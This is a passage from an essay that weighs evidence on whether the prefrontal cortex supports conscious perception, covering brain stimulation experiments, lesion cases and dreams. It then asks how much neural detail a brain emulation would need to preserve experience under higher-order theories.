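Patients' brains have had time to adapt, so researchers have also disturbed the prefrontal cortex in healthy people. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that cause electric currents in the cortex below. One version, continuous theta-burst stimulation, delivers short bursts of pulses for 20 to 40 seconds and seems to reduce the cortex's activity for some minutes afterwards. Participants can therefore do a task after the noise and twitching caused by the pulses have stopped.

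In 2010 Rounis and colleagues used this technique on 20 people, stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the region, in both hemispheres. The participants then saw a square and a diamond side by side for 33 milliseconds, followed by a second image that made the shapes hard to see. They said which side the diamond was on and whether their view of it was clear or unclear. A program adjusted the contrast so that they were right about 75 per cent of the time. After real stimulation, but not after sham stimulation, the clarity ratings became a worse guide to whether people were right. Defenders of prefrontal theories often cite this experiment.

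Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to repeat the result with the original software but changed some details, including the control condition. Stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can hurt and make the face twitch, so participants in the original study could probably tell it from the sham and may have expected to do worse after it. Bor and colleagues gave their control group real stimulation at the crown of the head instead. They also asked people whether they had any confidence in their answer or were guessing, rather than how clear the shapes looked.

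Bor and colleagues' first experiment had 90 participants in five groups, of whom they analysed 53. To measure metacognition, they subtracted d′ from meta-d′, which expresses how well confidence tracks accuracy in the same units as d′. Rounis and colleagues had found that prefrontal stimulation lowered this difference by 0.4 compared with the sham. Bor and colleagues found a rise of 0.06 compared with the control site, which is close to no effect. In their second experiment, 17 of 27 people gave usable data. After prefrontal stimulation, three got worse by at least 0.4 and four improved by at least as much. When these seven came back for control stimulation at the crown, six changed substantially again. Nobody showed the expected decline after prefrontal stimulation and no change after the control. The combined prefrontal data from both experiments were about three times as likely if the stimulation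 did nothing as if it had the effect that Rounis and colleagues reported.

The argument that followed was mainly about Bor and colleagues' decision to exclude participants with extreme response rates, such as a person who expressed confidence in more than 95 per cent of her correct answers. The calculation of meta-d′ converts these rates into positions on a normal distribution, which move towards infinity as a rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. A rise from 50 to 54 per cent moves the position by 0.10, while a rise from 95 to 99 per cent moves it by 0.68. A few chance responses at the extremes can therefore look like a large change in metacognition. The same criterion would also have excluded 13 of the 20 participants in the 2010 study.

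Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues summarised and answered their case the same year in *Response to Ruby et al*. In Ruby and colleagues' computer simulations, including the extreme participants did not produce more false positives. They concluded that the exclusions had only thrown away useful data, and pointed out that the first replication gave a significant result when everyone was included. Bor and colleagues answered that measurements that have broken down should be excluded, whatever the effect on the false positive rate. The significant result appeared on one of three measures, in a one-sided test without correction for multiple comparisons. It also came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group, and it vanished when Bor's group calculated meta-d′ by two other methods.

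Bor's group has the stronger argument about the exclusions, but its null results are weak evidence that the stimulation does nothing. According to Ruby's simulations, an experiment like the 2010 one had only a 31 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The figures for the two replications, after exclusions, were 41 and 31 per cent. At these rates, both replications would miss a real effect about four times in ten. Low power also makes the original result less trustworthy, since a small experiment that reaches significance tends to exaggerate the effect. Bor and colleagues themselves ask for a larger study with better targeting, graded ratings and several control sites.

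In 2016, however, Rahnev and colleagues found that theta-burst stimulation of an anterior and a dorsolateral prefrontal site made people better judges of their own perception. Ruby's group suggested that different parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex have different functions. That may be true, but if stimulating neighbouring sites can either improve or impair these judgements, almost any result will fit the theory until someone predicts in advance which sites will have which effect.

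### Judging faces

Both earlier groups had found their site by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot where stimulation made the hand move, a point that may lie over different tissue in different people. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, instead used a brain scan of each participant to position the coil over the left lateral prefrontal cortex or, for comparison, over an area that handles touch. Faces then appeared for about 17 milliseconds at six levels of contrast. In one task, 28 people judged whether each face was upright or upside down. In the other, 32 judged whether it was happy or fearful. After each answer, they rated on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen the face.

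After prefrontal stimulation, people's clarity ratings predicted less well whether they had judged the orientation correctly. At the contrast nearest each person's threshold, this effect was significant on two measures but not on a third, which corrects for task performance. When all six contrasts were analysed, all three measures showed the effect at intermediate contrasts, where the faces were hard but not impossible to see. People remained as accurate as before, and their average clarity ratings did not change significantly. Stimulation did not affect how well they judged their perception of emotions. The researchers advise caution about this difference between the tasks, since the direct comparison was significant on only one measure.

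Prefrontal stimulation also raised the clarity ratings that people gave after wrong answers about orientation. We would expect this if a disturbed reality monitor let through weak or misleading signals, giving people vivid but mistaken impressions. It would also happen if people saw the same faint blur as before and rated it carelessly. We cannot tell which happened from ratings alone, so a drop in metacognition is weaker support for a higher-order theory than it first appears.

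In 2014 Lak and colleagues chemically silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal region above the eyes, in rats. The rats told odours apart as well as before, but the time they would wait for a reward, which served as a measure of confidence, no longer reflected how likely they were to have chosen correctly. Together with the evidence from patients and the face experiment, this result makes it fairly likely that prefrontal cortex helps animals and people to evaluate their own perceptual decisions. The disagreement about magnetic stimulation concerns how reliably one technique can disturb that ability.

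### Whether perception itself changes

There is less evidence that prefrontal damage changes what people see. In the most relevant study of patients, Del Cul and colleagues (2009) showed people with prefrontal lesions a stimulus for 16 milliseconds and then masked it with another. The patients needed slightly better viewing conditions than healthy people to report seeing it. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...*, point out that the patients still saw the stimuli, and infer that the prefrontal cortex only influences the areas that produce experience. *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* (Odegaard, Knight and Lau, 2017, a companion article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*) takes the opposite side, stressing that the lesions affected what patients said they saw more than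 how well they performed.

A monitor with a strict criterion would raise the threshold for seeing. But the prefrontal cortex also sends signals back to the visual system. In 2000 Barceló and colleagues studied people with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex on one side. The patients had trouble detecting targets on the side of space opposite the damage, and their visual areas responded more weakly to what appeared there. Someone with such damage could therefore see less because her first-order states are poorer, which a first-order theorist could accept. For the same reason, a badly copied prefrontal cortex might degrade the activity of a perfectly copied visual cortex.

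Electrical stimulation inside the skull is a more direct test, because patients can say at once whether anything has changed. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe how the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield developed this approach in the 1930s and 1940s. He stimulated the brains of awake epilepsy patients to find areas he should not remove, and asked them what they experienced. Surgeons still do something similar with implanted electrodes.

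*Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (Raccah, Block and Fox, 2021) reviews the results of stimulating the prefrontal cortex. It first sets out what each theory should predict. If the prefrontal cortex represents the content of experience a second time, stimulating it while a patient looks at her doctor's face should distort the face. If it holds only pointers to sensory states, stimulation should disrupt the patient's current perception or make her conscious of some other sensory state. Stimulation should not produce an unrelated hallucination on either view.

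Researchers stimulated 1,537 sites across the whole cortex in 67 patients. In areas devoted to a single sense, such as the primary visual cortex, patients noticed an effect up to 67 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest in the most anterior prefrontal cortex, part of which Fleming's patients had lost. Raccah and colleagues, two of whom had helped to run the stimulation study, know of no published report of an effect there. The two findings are compatible if this area evaluates perceptions that other parts of the brain produce, but they fit less well with a theory that its activity makes those perceptions conscious.

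A few patients have reported experiences when stimulated further back in the lateral prefrontal cortex. One saw "a church, a castle, a big room", though she also described the experience as a rush of thoughts. Others had a thought about a children's game or about an unspecified person, with no visual image. Only one case resembles what the theories predict. A patient whom Vignal and colleagues stimulated in 2000 said that the doctor's face changed into other faces, some with glasses or hats. But the patient had already reported similar faces while looking at the doctor's white coat, so the stimulation may have caused a hallucination rather than altered an existing perception.

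Stimulation has clearer effects in two other parts of the region. In the orbitofrontal cortex of 22 patients, stimulating about 17 per cent of 172 sites produced an experience, usually a smell, a taste or a bodily feeling and sometimes an emotion, but never a change in vision. In the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, stimulation made two patients feel a strong determination to get through an approaching difficulty, which one compared to driving into a storm. Raccah and colleagues conclude that these areas may support the emotional side of experience. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, which argues for that theory, cites the same research as evidence that prefrontal activity can produce conscious experience, without distinguishing this from a general role in perception. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, since a region can contribute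 feelings of its own without making sights and sounds conscious.

Prefrontal stimulation rarely changes what patients see, but how much this counts against higher-order theories depends on what the current does. Nobody knows whether it excites neurons, inhibits them or does both. In the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so activating a small patch can produce a flash of light in one place. Prefrontal neurons with different roles lie close together, so the same current may activate a mixture that produces no particular experience. The patients' reports may also have missed subtle effects, because they answered open questions such as whether they had noticed any change. Fleming's patients would probably have answered no to that question, and it took 200 trials each to reveal their deficit. Still, if pointers in the lateral prefrontal cortex make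 sights conscious, it is surprising that stimulating them so rarely makes anything vanish or appear. Raccah and colleagues are right to regard this as a problem for versions of both Lau's and Rosenthal's theories that place the higher-order state there.

### Lobotomies and large lesions

The oldest argument against prefrontal theories comes from people who lost much of the prefrontal cortex and seemed to go on seeing normally. Many later writers know these cases through a 1999 article by the neurologist Daniel Pollen. In 2014 the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch used evidence of this kind against higher-order theories. He argued that if higher-order states depend on the prefrontal cortex, losing it should produce striking gaps in experience, as losing part of the visual cortex does.

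Boly and colleagues collect the main examples of patients with prefrontal damage. Patient A had large parts of both frontal lobes surgically removed in the 1930s. He once toured the Neurological Institute in a party of five that included two eminent neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual about him. KM had extensive tissue removed from both sides to treat epilepsy, and his IQ score improved afterwards. A young man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes, but he later married, raised two children and never complained of trouble with perception. In the 1940s surgeons removed selected prefrontal areas from psychiatric patients, who remained fully conscious.

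Boly and colleagues contrast these patients with people in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. About half of the people left in this state by a head injury have frontal damage at first, but that damage does not predict whether they will recover. Damage to the rear part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres, does predict whether they will recover, and 98 per cent of those still in a vegetative state after a year have such damage. This suggests that being conscious at all depends more on the back of the brain than on the front. The evidence is indirect, though, because an injury violent enough to tear those fibres usually damages much of the rest of the brain too.

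Odegaard and colleagues reply that the famous operations removed less than people think. Images of Patient A's brain after his death show that large parts of the right prefrontal cortex had survived. Penfield and the psychologist Donald Hebb, who reported KM's case, estimated that the operation had removed about a third of his frontal lobes. The frontal lobes also include motor areas, so he lost a larger share of his prefrontal cortex, but much of it remained. The psychiatric operations were partial too. Lobotomy in the usual sense is an even weaker test, since the surgeon cut some of the fibres connecting the prefrontal cortex to the rest of the brain and left most of the tissue in place.

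The reports also depend on coarse observation. A neurologist walking through a hospital with Patient A would notice if the patient bumped into furniture, but not if his threshold for seeing faint flashes had risen or his confidence had stopped tracking his accuracy. The patients could therefore have had the deficits that Fleming and Del Cul found. But the cases make it hard to believe that any single prefrontal area is necessary for ordinary visual experience, since between them the patients lost most of the candidate areas.

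Nobody has properly tested perception in a person with no prefrontal cortex. According to Odegaard and colleagues, people with very large lesions on both sides of the lateral prefrontal cortex often seem almost completely cut off from the world. They show no initiative and hardly move, and researchers rarely publish detailed accounts of them because they cannot take part in tests. Robert Knight, one of those colleagues, has examined such patients. People with large lesions further back may be blind or unable to combine the features of objects, but they remain alert and engaged with other people.

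The evidence from Knight's patients comes closer than any other in humans to showing that prefrontal damage abolishes experience, but it is far from conclusive, because a person who does not respond may still see. Some people with damage to the medial frontal lobe develop akinetic mutism, in which their eyes follow an examiner but they neither speak nor obey instructions. Boly and colleagues report that those who recover typically say they had been conscious all along but had lacked the motivation to respond. Their lesions were in a different part of the frontal lobe from those of Knight's patients, so their testimony does not settle what Knight's patients experience. It does show that a lack of response is weak evidence of a lack of experience.

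### How the brain might hide the loss

Defenders of prefrontal theories also argue that the brain compensates for damage. Most lesions affect one side, and Voytek and colleagues found in 2010 that the intact side can take over some of the lost function. Nearly everyone agrees that working memory involves the prefrontal cortex, yet it sometimes survives damage to one side with little or no loss. If mild effects showed that the region plays no part in consciousness, they would also show that it plays no part in working memory. This is a fair reason not to treat mild effects as disproof of prefrontal theories, but it isn't evidence for them.

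Temporary inactivation leaves the brain less time to adapt. In 2017 Miyamoto and colleagues chemically inactivated parts of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys and found that the animals became worse at judging their own memories, the ability that Fleming's patients had kept. Odegaard and colleagues suggest that the patients may have lost it too and then regained it with the help of other areas. Both findings are about judgement, and neither shows that any experience disappeared.

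Much larger lesions can have more severe effects. In the 1980s Richard Nakamura and Mortimer Mishkin found that monkeys could become lastingly blind, judging by their behaviour, after surgery that spared the visual cortex but removed extensive cortex outside it, including frontal and parietal areas. Having a visual cortex is therefore not enough for an animal to be able to use it. Higher-order theorists can say that the surgery destroyed every system capable of representing the visual states, and workspace theorists can say that it left no other systems to receive visual information. The experiment doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex in particular is responsible, because the surgery removed much more than that. It also doesn't establish that the monkeys lost visual experience, since a monkey whose visual cortex can't influence its actions would behave as if blind whatever it experienced.

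Judging by the monkeys, an emulation that left out every area receiving signals from the visual cortex would behave as though it could not see, and no test of its behaviour would reveal whether it had visual experiences. If the emulation had errors in only one prefrontal area, the rest of the network might compensate as a patient's brain does, but only if it could still change its own connections.

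Planned experiments may give better evidence. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes work with monkeys and mice in which researchers will manipulate the prefrontal cortex and check whether the posterior parietal cortex still carries information about what the animal perceives. Neither theory being tested is a higher-order one, but a clear result would matter to higher-order theorists too. If the parietal information stayed the same, they could still say that it had become unconscious, but they would need other evidence that the animal's experience had changed, such as a loss of confidence or a failure to tell real stimuli from imagined ones.

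### Dreams

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is less active during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep than during waking life. Yet when researchers wake people from REM sleep, they report dreaming about 95 per cent of the time, and their dreams are often vivid. If visual experience needed a fully working dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, we would expect dreams to be dim or rare.

Boly and colleagues put more weight on comparisons within a single stage of sleep, because waking and sleeping brains differ in too many ways. People woken from non-REM sleep report dreams about 60 per cent of the time, so researchers can compare brain activity just before a dream report with activity before a report of nothing. The difference lies mainly in parietal and occipital areas, which Boly and colleagues call a "posterior hot zone". Part of the difference could reflect memory, since someone who forgot a dream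 would also report nothing.

Higher-order theorists can reply that lower activity doesn't mean no activity. Other prefrontal areas, especially on the inner surface, remain active during REM sleep. Lau's theory also fits the fact that dreamers usually take even absurd scenes to be real, which is what we would expect from a monitor that has become too lenient and classifies the brain's own signals as coming from the world. On this account, dreamers have vivid experiences because the monitor is working badly, and would have none if it stopped altogether. The account is plausible but hard to test while nobody knows which prefrontal areas the monitor occupies. For now, dreams are stronger evidence against placing the higher-order state in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than against higher-order theories in general.

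## Whether an emulation must copy individual neurons

Nobody knows which prefrontal areas contain the reality monitor, but an emulator who copied every neuron in the region would not need to know. That would be enormously expensive, so it matters whether an emulation really needs so much detail. Higher-order theories seem to imply that it does not, because they explain consciousness by what mental states represent and do, without mentioning cells. The reasoning has four steps:

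1. A mental state is conscious because its subject represents herself as being in it.
2. To represent herself in this way, she needs a higher-order state, and what makes something a higher-order state is its causal role.
3. Different kinds of parts can fill the same causal role.
4. Therefore, neurons do not matter in themselves. Copying them matters only so far as it preserves the causal roles.

In *Everything and More* (2022), a sceptical assessment of brain emulation, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum briefly makes this argument. He writes that higher-order theory relies on one mental state monitoring another, and that monitoring "does not involve implementation or machinery at all". He is sceptical of emulation for other reasons, including doubts about whether any such theory is true.

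### Whether higher-order theories entail functionalism

A higher-order theorist can accept the first step and reject the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theorists first explain consciousness in terms of thoughts and awareness, and many also favour a further reduction to neurophysiology. The transitivity principle allows a theorist to make that reduction by identifying the woman's awareness of seeing red with a particular kind of activity in particular prefrontal cells, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. A chip that did the same job would then lack the awareness, just as a clear, drinkable liquid with a different molecular structure would not be water.

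Mandelbaum agrees that such a position is possible but cannot think of anyone who holds it. David Armstrong, who proposed the inner-sense theory, came close, since he identified each mental state with the brain state that fills its causal role. But on his approach the role determines which state counts, so a different physical state could fill that role in a creature built differently. A theorist who insisted on neurons would have to explain why this kind of cell matters, and nothing in the higher-order part of the theory explains this.

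Someone could also reject the second step because causal roles leave out history. Some philosophers think that what a state represents depends partly on what evolution or learning shaped it to indicate. A newly built monitor would have no such history of its own. One reply is that it would inherit the original monitor's history, as a reprinted sentence keeps its meaning. If that reply fails, copying every neuron would not help either, because the copied neurons would be just as new.

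Software illustrates the claim that different parts can fill the same role. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, point out that the same word processor runs on Windows and on Unix, although the underlying code and hardware differ. They also show a scan of a person with a strongly reduced brain volume who lives a normal life and has no cognitive problems. The scan suggests that a brain can work without the usual anatomy. It is not evidence about silicon, since this person still has neurons.

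Michel and Lau defend a functional theory in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, but they are cautious about the third step. They accept that an artificial system could be conscious in principle, but they think philosophers have overestimated how many ways there are to fill a given role. For example, nobody could make a reality monitor out of Swiss cheese. Artificial networks trained on a task that brains perform often come to resemble brains, which suggests that some tasks have few solutions. A monitor also has to keep up in real time with a sensory system and a reasoning system. Michel and Lau think the only efficient design might be so similar to nervous tissue that it would "essentially be biological".

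They also expect that many people would accept an AI as conscious if it performed exactly as a human does and was known to match the human mind at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational and algorithmic levels. The computational level is what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level is the steps and representations it uses, whatever its physical machinery. Suppose one monitor compares each signal with an estimate of the noise, while another looks up the answer in a huge table of past cases. Their outputs might be identical, but they would match only at the computational level. By this standard, an emulation would not need neurons, but its monitor would have to use the same algorithm as the brain's.

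### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion in 1995 without relying on a higher-order theory. He argued that a system with the same functional organisation as a person would have the same experiences, whatever its material. He thinks function and experience go together as a law of nature, which is enough for emulation, although he does not think function fully explains experience.

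Suppose surgeons replace the woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to any input with exactly the signals its neuron would have sent. The rest of her brain and her behaviour therefore carry on as before. Eventually she has no neurons left. If the final system has no experience, her experience must have disappeared along the way. It might have vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced a particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that one neuron could make so much difference. If it faded gradually instead, at some point she would look at the bright red dot and have only a dull pink experience, while sincerely insisting that it looked as bright as ever. Her reasoning would be normal, yet she would be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that her experience would not fade.

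He uses a second case to argue that her experience would not change in kind either. The surgeons leave one of her neural circuits in place and install a silicon duplicate beside it, with a switch between them. If the duplicate made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make the dot's apparent colour alternate between red and blue. She would not notice, because her functional organisation would be the same throughout.

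The argument depends on how badly people can misjudge their own experience. Some people who have lost their sight through brain damage deny that they are blind, so large errors do happen. Chalmers would answer that their reasoning is impaired and the woman's is not. But nobody has met a person with a half-silicon brain, and someone who thinks experience depends on biology can say that our sense of what is plausible is no guide to such a case. The worry hardly arises on Rosenthal's version of higher-order theory. If the woman's thoughts about her own seeing survive the replacement, so does her experience, because what it is like for her depends on how her mental life appears to her.

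Chalmers's conclusion concerns what neurons are made of, not how much of their detail an emulation can leave out. His chips reproduce everything in a neuron that affects its signals, including its response to the chemicals around it. A model neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold does less, so his argument does not show that a brain made of these models would keep the woman's experiences.

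Emulators might hope to save effort by replacing the whole monitor with one device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, instead of replacing its neurons separately. Doerig and colleagues consider replacing part of the visual cortex this way. Signals there travel in loops, but mathematically, a network without loops can approximate the same overall behaviour as closely as one likes. A patient with such an implant would behave as before and report no difference. Doerig and colleagues use the example to argue that experiments cannot support theories on which consciousness depends on the loops themselves. They do not claim to have shown that the patient's experience would stay the same.

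On a higher-order theory, the size of the replaced part matters more than this example suggests. If the device replaces only the monitor, the sensory state remains in the visual cortex and the device still outputs the verdict. If one device replaces both the visual cortex and the monitor, it might turn signals from the eyes directly into beliefs, leaving no separate sensory state for a verdict to be about. The woman's behaviour could be the same in both cases, but on the joint-determination view, only the first device would be sure to preserve her experience. An emulator could therefore simplify the inside of each part but would have to keep the two parts separate.

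### The case for biological computation

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru published an objection to this approach, called "biological computationalism", in December 2025. They accept that brains compute but deny that the computation is a program that could run on something else. The NESS's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a blog post about their paper, lists three parts of the theory. First, the brain combines discrete events, such as the firing of neurons, with continuous processes, such as changing voltage fields and chemical gradients, and the two affect each other. Second, what happens at one scale in the brain depends on what happens at the others, so there is no clean division between software and hardware. Third, the need to save energy shapes how the brain computes. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their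 claim that the mixed computation and the inseparable scales are "essential to the brain's mode of computation".

Milinkovic and Aru do not require living cells. According to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, they care most about whether a system performs the right kind of computation, and a new material could qualify. Research in Estonia (2026) describes this as a search for the right kind of "computing matter" rather than the right program. On this view, a machine with real continuous voltages might be conscious, while a digital computer that only calculated those voltages might not. Chalmers's argument rules out a lack of consciousness less firmly for a digital emulation than for the silicon chips, because each chip physically takes a neuron's place among real signals.

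The blogger accepts the first two parts of the theory but thinks the energy limits may be incidental to consciousness. He also thinks a virtual brain would probably be conscious, even if its hardware worked quite differently. Hakwan Lau gives a broader reply in a social media post, reported in SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025). He asks why we should think consciousness needs special biological computation when we don't think this about other things the body does, such as controlling movement.

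Lau's question is a good one for a higher-order theorist, because the theory describes consciousness as the result of a job that systems can do in different ways. The question will not persuade someone who doubts that description. A robot arm can move without a controller that resembles a spinal cord, and everyone agrees on what counts as moving, but people disagree about what counts as having an experience. Milinkovic and Aru's claim about scales is harder for Lau to set aside, because it could be true even if his theory is right. If fine chemical events constantly affect which signals the monitor accepts, a model that omits them will not do the monitor's job properly.

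Mandelbaum makes a similar point about the brain's chemistry. A connectome, the map of connections between neurons, leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which alter how neurons respond. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Researchers have found that they act on every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans*. Drugs that alter people's brain chemistry can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing the connections. Mandelbaum concludes that we may have to choose between two positions. One is a biological theory like Block's, on which consciousness depends on our specific neural hardware, perhaps on the way it converts information between electrical and chemical forms. The other is a functionalism whose relevant functions lie below the level of neurons.

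The first position contradicts the four-step argument because it makes neurons matter in themselves. The second is compatible with it, since a causal role that depends on chemistry is still a causal role. Mandelbaum's evidence does not decide between the two, but it counts against the idea that copying the wiring is enough to copy the roles. This could matter for a reality monitor. For example, if a neuromodulator makes visual neurons more excitable, the monitor's criterion may need to rise to match, and an emulation without neuromodulators could not make that adjustment. But Mandelbaum goes too far when he suggests that emulators might then need to copy the brain molecule by molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale includes states of modulation from level 5, but the positions of individual molecules only from level 10.

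Mandelbaum also argues that without neuromodulators, an emulation might have no desires or motivation. Many philosophers think a state is a belief only if it can combine with desires to produce action, so such an emulation might not have beliefs either. This is speculative, but if true it would be a serious problem for Lau's theory, which requires the monitor to send its verdicts to a system that forms beliefs.

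### What consciousness consists in and what copying requires

Even if the argument succeeds and neurons do not matter in themselves, the builder of an emulation may still have to copy them. Someone who knows that an old calculator adds numbers can replace it with one line of code, but someone who does not know what it does has to trace the circuit and reproduce it to get the same behavior. In the same way, a builder who does not know what the monitor computes has to copy whatever parts carry out the computation, which may mean every neuron and its chemistry. A particular method of copying may therefore need far more detail than the theory itself requires of the finished emulation.

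Sandberg and Bostrom designed their 2008 roadmap to work despite this kind of ignorance. They propose that emulators need a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which those components change from moment to moment, but do not need to understand why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if synchronised rhythms turn out to be important for combining concepts, and these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, then a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if nobody was looking for them. A higher-order state that arises from the activity of neurons would appear in the emulation in the same way.

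Sandberg and Bostrom describe a trade-off between understanding and computing power. Coarser models need less computing but more understanding, because someone has to work out what each region does. A level 1 model on their scale would need a complete account of the monitor's function, which nobody has. At level 5 or 6, builders could reproduce metarepresentation without knowing anything about it. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, since the first builders will not yet know what they can safely leave out.

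An emulation can leave out fine detail only if the brain has scale separation, meaning a level below which finer detail stops mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast a laser, whose light can be accurately predicted as it grows and fades without following every atom, with a turbulent fluid, whose large-scale flow cannot be predicted without simulating the small-scale motion. They concede that emulating the brain is infeasible if it is like the fluid at every scale. They suggest several possible separations. For example, a simple rule might replace the chemistry of each synapse, or the average concentration of a substance might replace its individual molecules. They think it less likely that the activity of minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons, could replace that of single cells.

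Some evidence counts against the coarsest of these options. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decisions. A model that contained only the average activity of thousands of neurons would miss such effects. But the stimulation was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show that single neurons often determine what an animal perceives in ordinary conditions. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, takes the opposite view from Milinkovic and Aru. He treats the all-or-nothing firing of neurons as an implementation detail and holds that averages over many neurons and over time carry the information in sensory areas. If he is right, a coarser model of the visual cortex might be enough. He proposes this view as part of a framework and does not test it by building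 such a model.

Scale separation in the monitor depends partly on how much its verdicts vary. Suppose a neuron's chemistry shifts the monitor's criterion by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. The woman might then report one extra faint dot in several hundred trials, which no observer could tell from chance. If the shift were one standard deviation, she would see many dots that were not there. Nobody has measured which fine details of prefrontal neurons have effects of either size, so an emulator would currently have to include them all or guess which ones matter.

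### A finely copied visual cortex with a programmed monitor

Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation could use different amounts of detail in different parts. They give the example of a computer emulator, which can do arithmetic on its own processor without imitating every operation of the original machine, but may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an effect of an analogue video circuit.

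A builder who accepted Lau's theory could apply this to the brain by copying the woman's visual cortex neuron by neuron and replacing her monitor with a program. The program would have to sort the activity of the simulated visual neurons as her monitor did, and send its pointers and verdicts to the systems that form beliefs, in a form they could use.

The builder has to copy the visual cortex in detail because it contains what the pointer refers to. It determines which shades the woman can tell apart and, on quality space theory, how they look to her. The monitor only has to produce the right verdicts in the right way. The design is attractive because the region copied in detail is the one that scientists understand better and that carries the richest information.

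Delivering the verdicts is probably the hardest part of the program's job. If the builder copied the belief systems from the woman's brain, those systems would depend on signals from thousands of particular nerve fibres, in patterns they had learned to interpret over her lifetime. The program would have to imitate those patterns, so its builder would need to know the monitor's outputs in detail, even while ignoring its inner workings. The builder would also need to know the woman's criterion. If the original monitor sent signals back to the visual cortex, the program would have to send them too.

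The builder would also have to know where the monitor ends. Prefrontal neurons with different roles lie close together, and some may have more than one role. Replacing the region with the program could remove part of the woman's working memory or ability to plan. A cautious builder might copy the whole prefrontal cortex in detail and use the programmed monitor only for comparison, but that would avoid little of the detailed copying.

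Other versions of higher-order theory make the design even less attractive. On Rosenthal's version, the program would need to form thoughts. These use the same concepts as the woman's other thinking, so the builder could not neatly separate the program from her memory and knowledge. If Gennaro is right that the higher-order state depends on feedback among areas further back in the brain, the monitor and the visual system overlap, and the builder would have to copy both in detail.

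### How much information the higher-order state must hold

An invented example shows how much the demand depends on the theory. Suppose the woman's visual cortex has 1,024 groups of neurons, each of which represents one feature, such as a colour at a place. A pointer to one of these groups needs 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the monitor distinguishes eight levels of reliability, the verdict needs another 3 bits, for a total of 13. If the prefrontal cortex instead represents all 1,024 features again, each at one of eight strengths, it needs

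1,024 × 3 = 3,072 bits

which is about 236 times as many. Intermediate cases are possible too. If the monitor can hold twenty pointers at once, it needs 260 bits. On Block's mixed view, the prefrontal cortex might represent 16 general features, such as red or rectangular, at eight strengths each, and use one pointer for the exact shade. That would take 48 + 13 = 61 bits.

| What the higher-order state contains | Calculation | Bits |
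|---|---|---|
| One pointer and its verdict | 10 + 3 | 13 |
| 16 general features, one pointer and its verdict | 16 × 3 + 13 | 61 |
| Twenty pointers with verdicts | 20 × 13 | 260 |
| A verdict on every group of neurons | 1,024 × 3 | 3,072 |
| Every feature represented again | 1,024 × 3 | 3,072 |

The fourth row shows that pointers save information only if the monitor is selective. A monitor that constantly rated the reliability of all 1,024 groups would need as many bits as a complete second representation, although those bits would encode different content. Whether the woman's monitor picks out a few signals or rates them all therefore matters to builders as well as theorists.

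These figures describe only what the higher-order state must contain. To choose which 13 bits to send, the monitor may still have to examine all 1,024 groups and estimate the noise in each. On the pointer view, an emulator has far fewer bits to copy, but an error in one of them can do more damage. With ordinary binary numbers, one wrong bit in the address could direct the woman's belief system to an unrelated feature, so that she seemed to see a blue edge instead of a red dot. One wrong bit in a complete representation would change the strength of a single feature by at most four levels.

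### The small-network argument

If experience requires only a sensory state and a small higher-order state about it, then very simple systems may be conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, raise this problem for theories of consciousness in general. For each theory they consider, they describe a tiny network that satisfies it but that few people would call conscious. If signals travelling in loops are enough for consciousness, then two neurons that excite each other are conscious. About seven neurons are enough to satisfy a theory that requires competition between representations, and nine can satisfy a proposed measure of complexity.

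Herzog and colleagues mention metarepresentation in a single sentence and do not design a network for it, but one is easy to design with three neurons. Neuron A responds to red light but sometimes fires without any. Neuron B fires only when A's activity exceeds its usual noise. Once B activates neuron C, C keeps itself active and makes a motor turn towards the light. B's firing indicates that A's activity reflects the world, and C acts a little like a stubborn belief. Lau's robot is similar but larger. Almost nobody thinks that three neurons have experiences, so if they meet the theory's conditions, the theory must have left something out.

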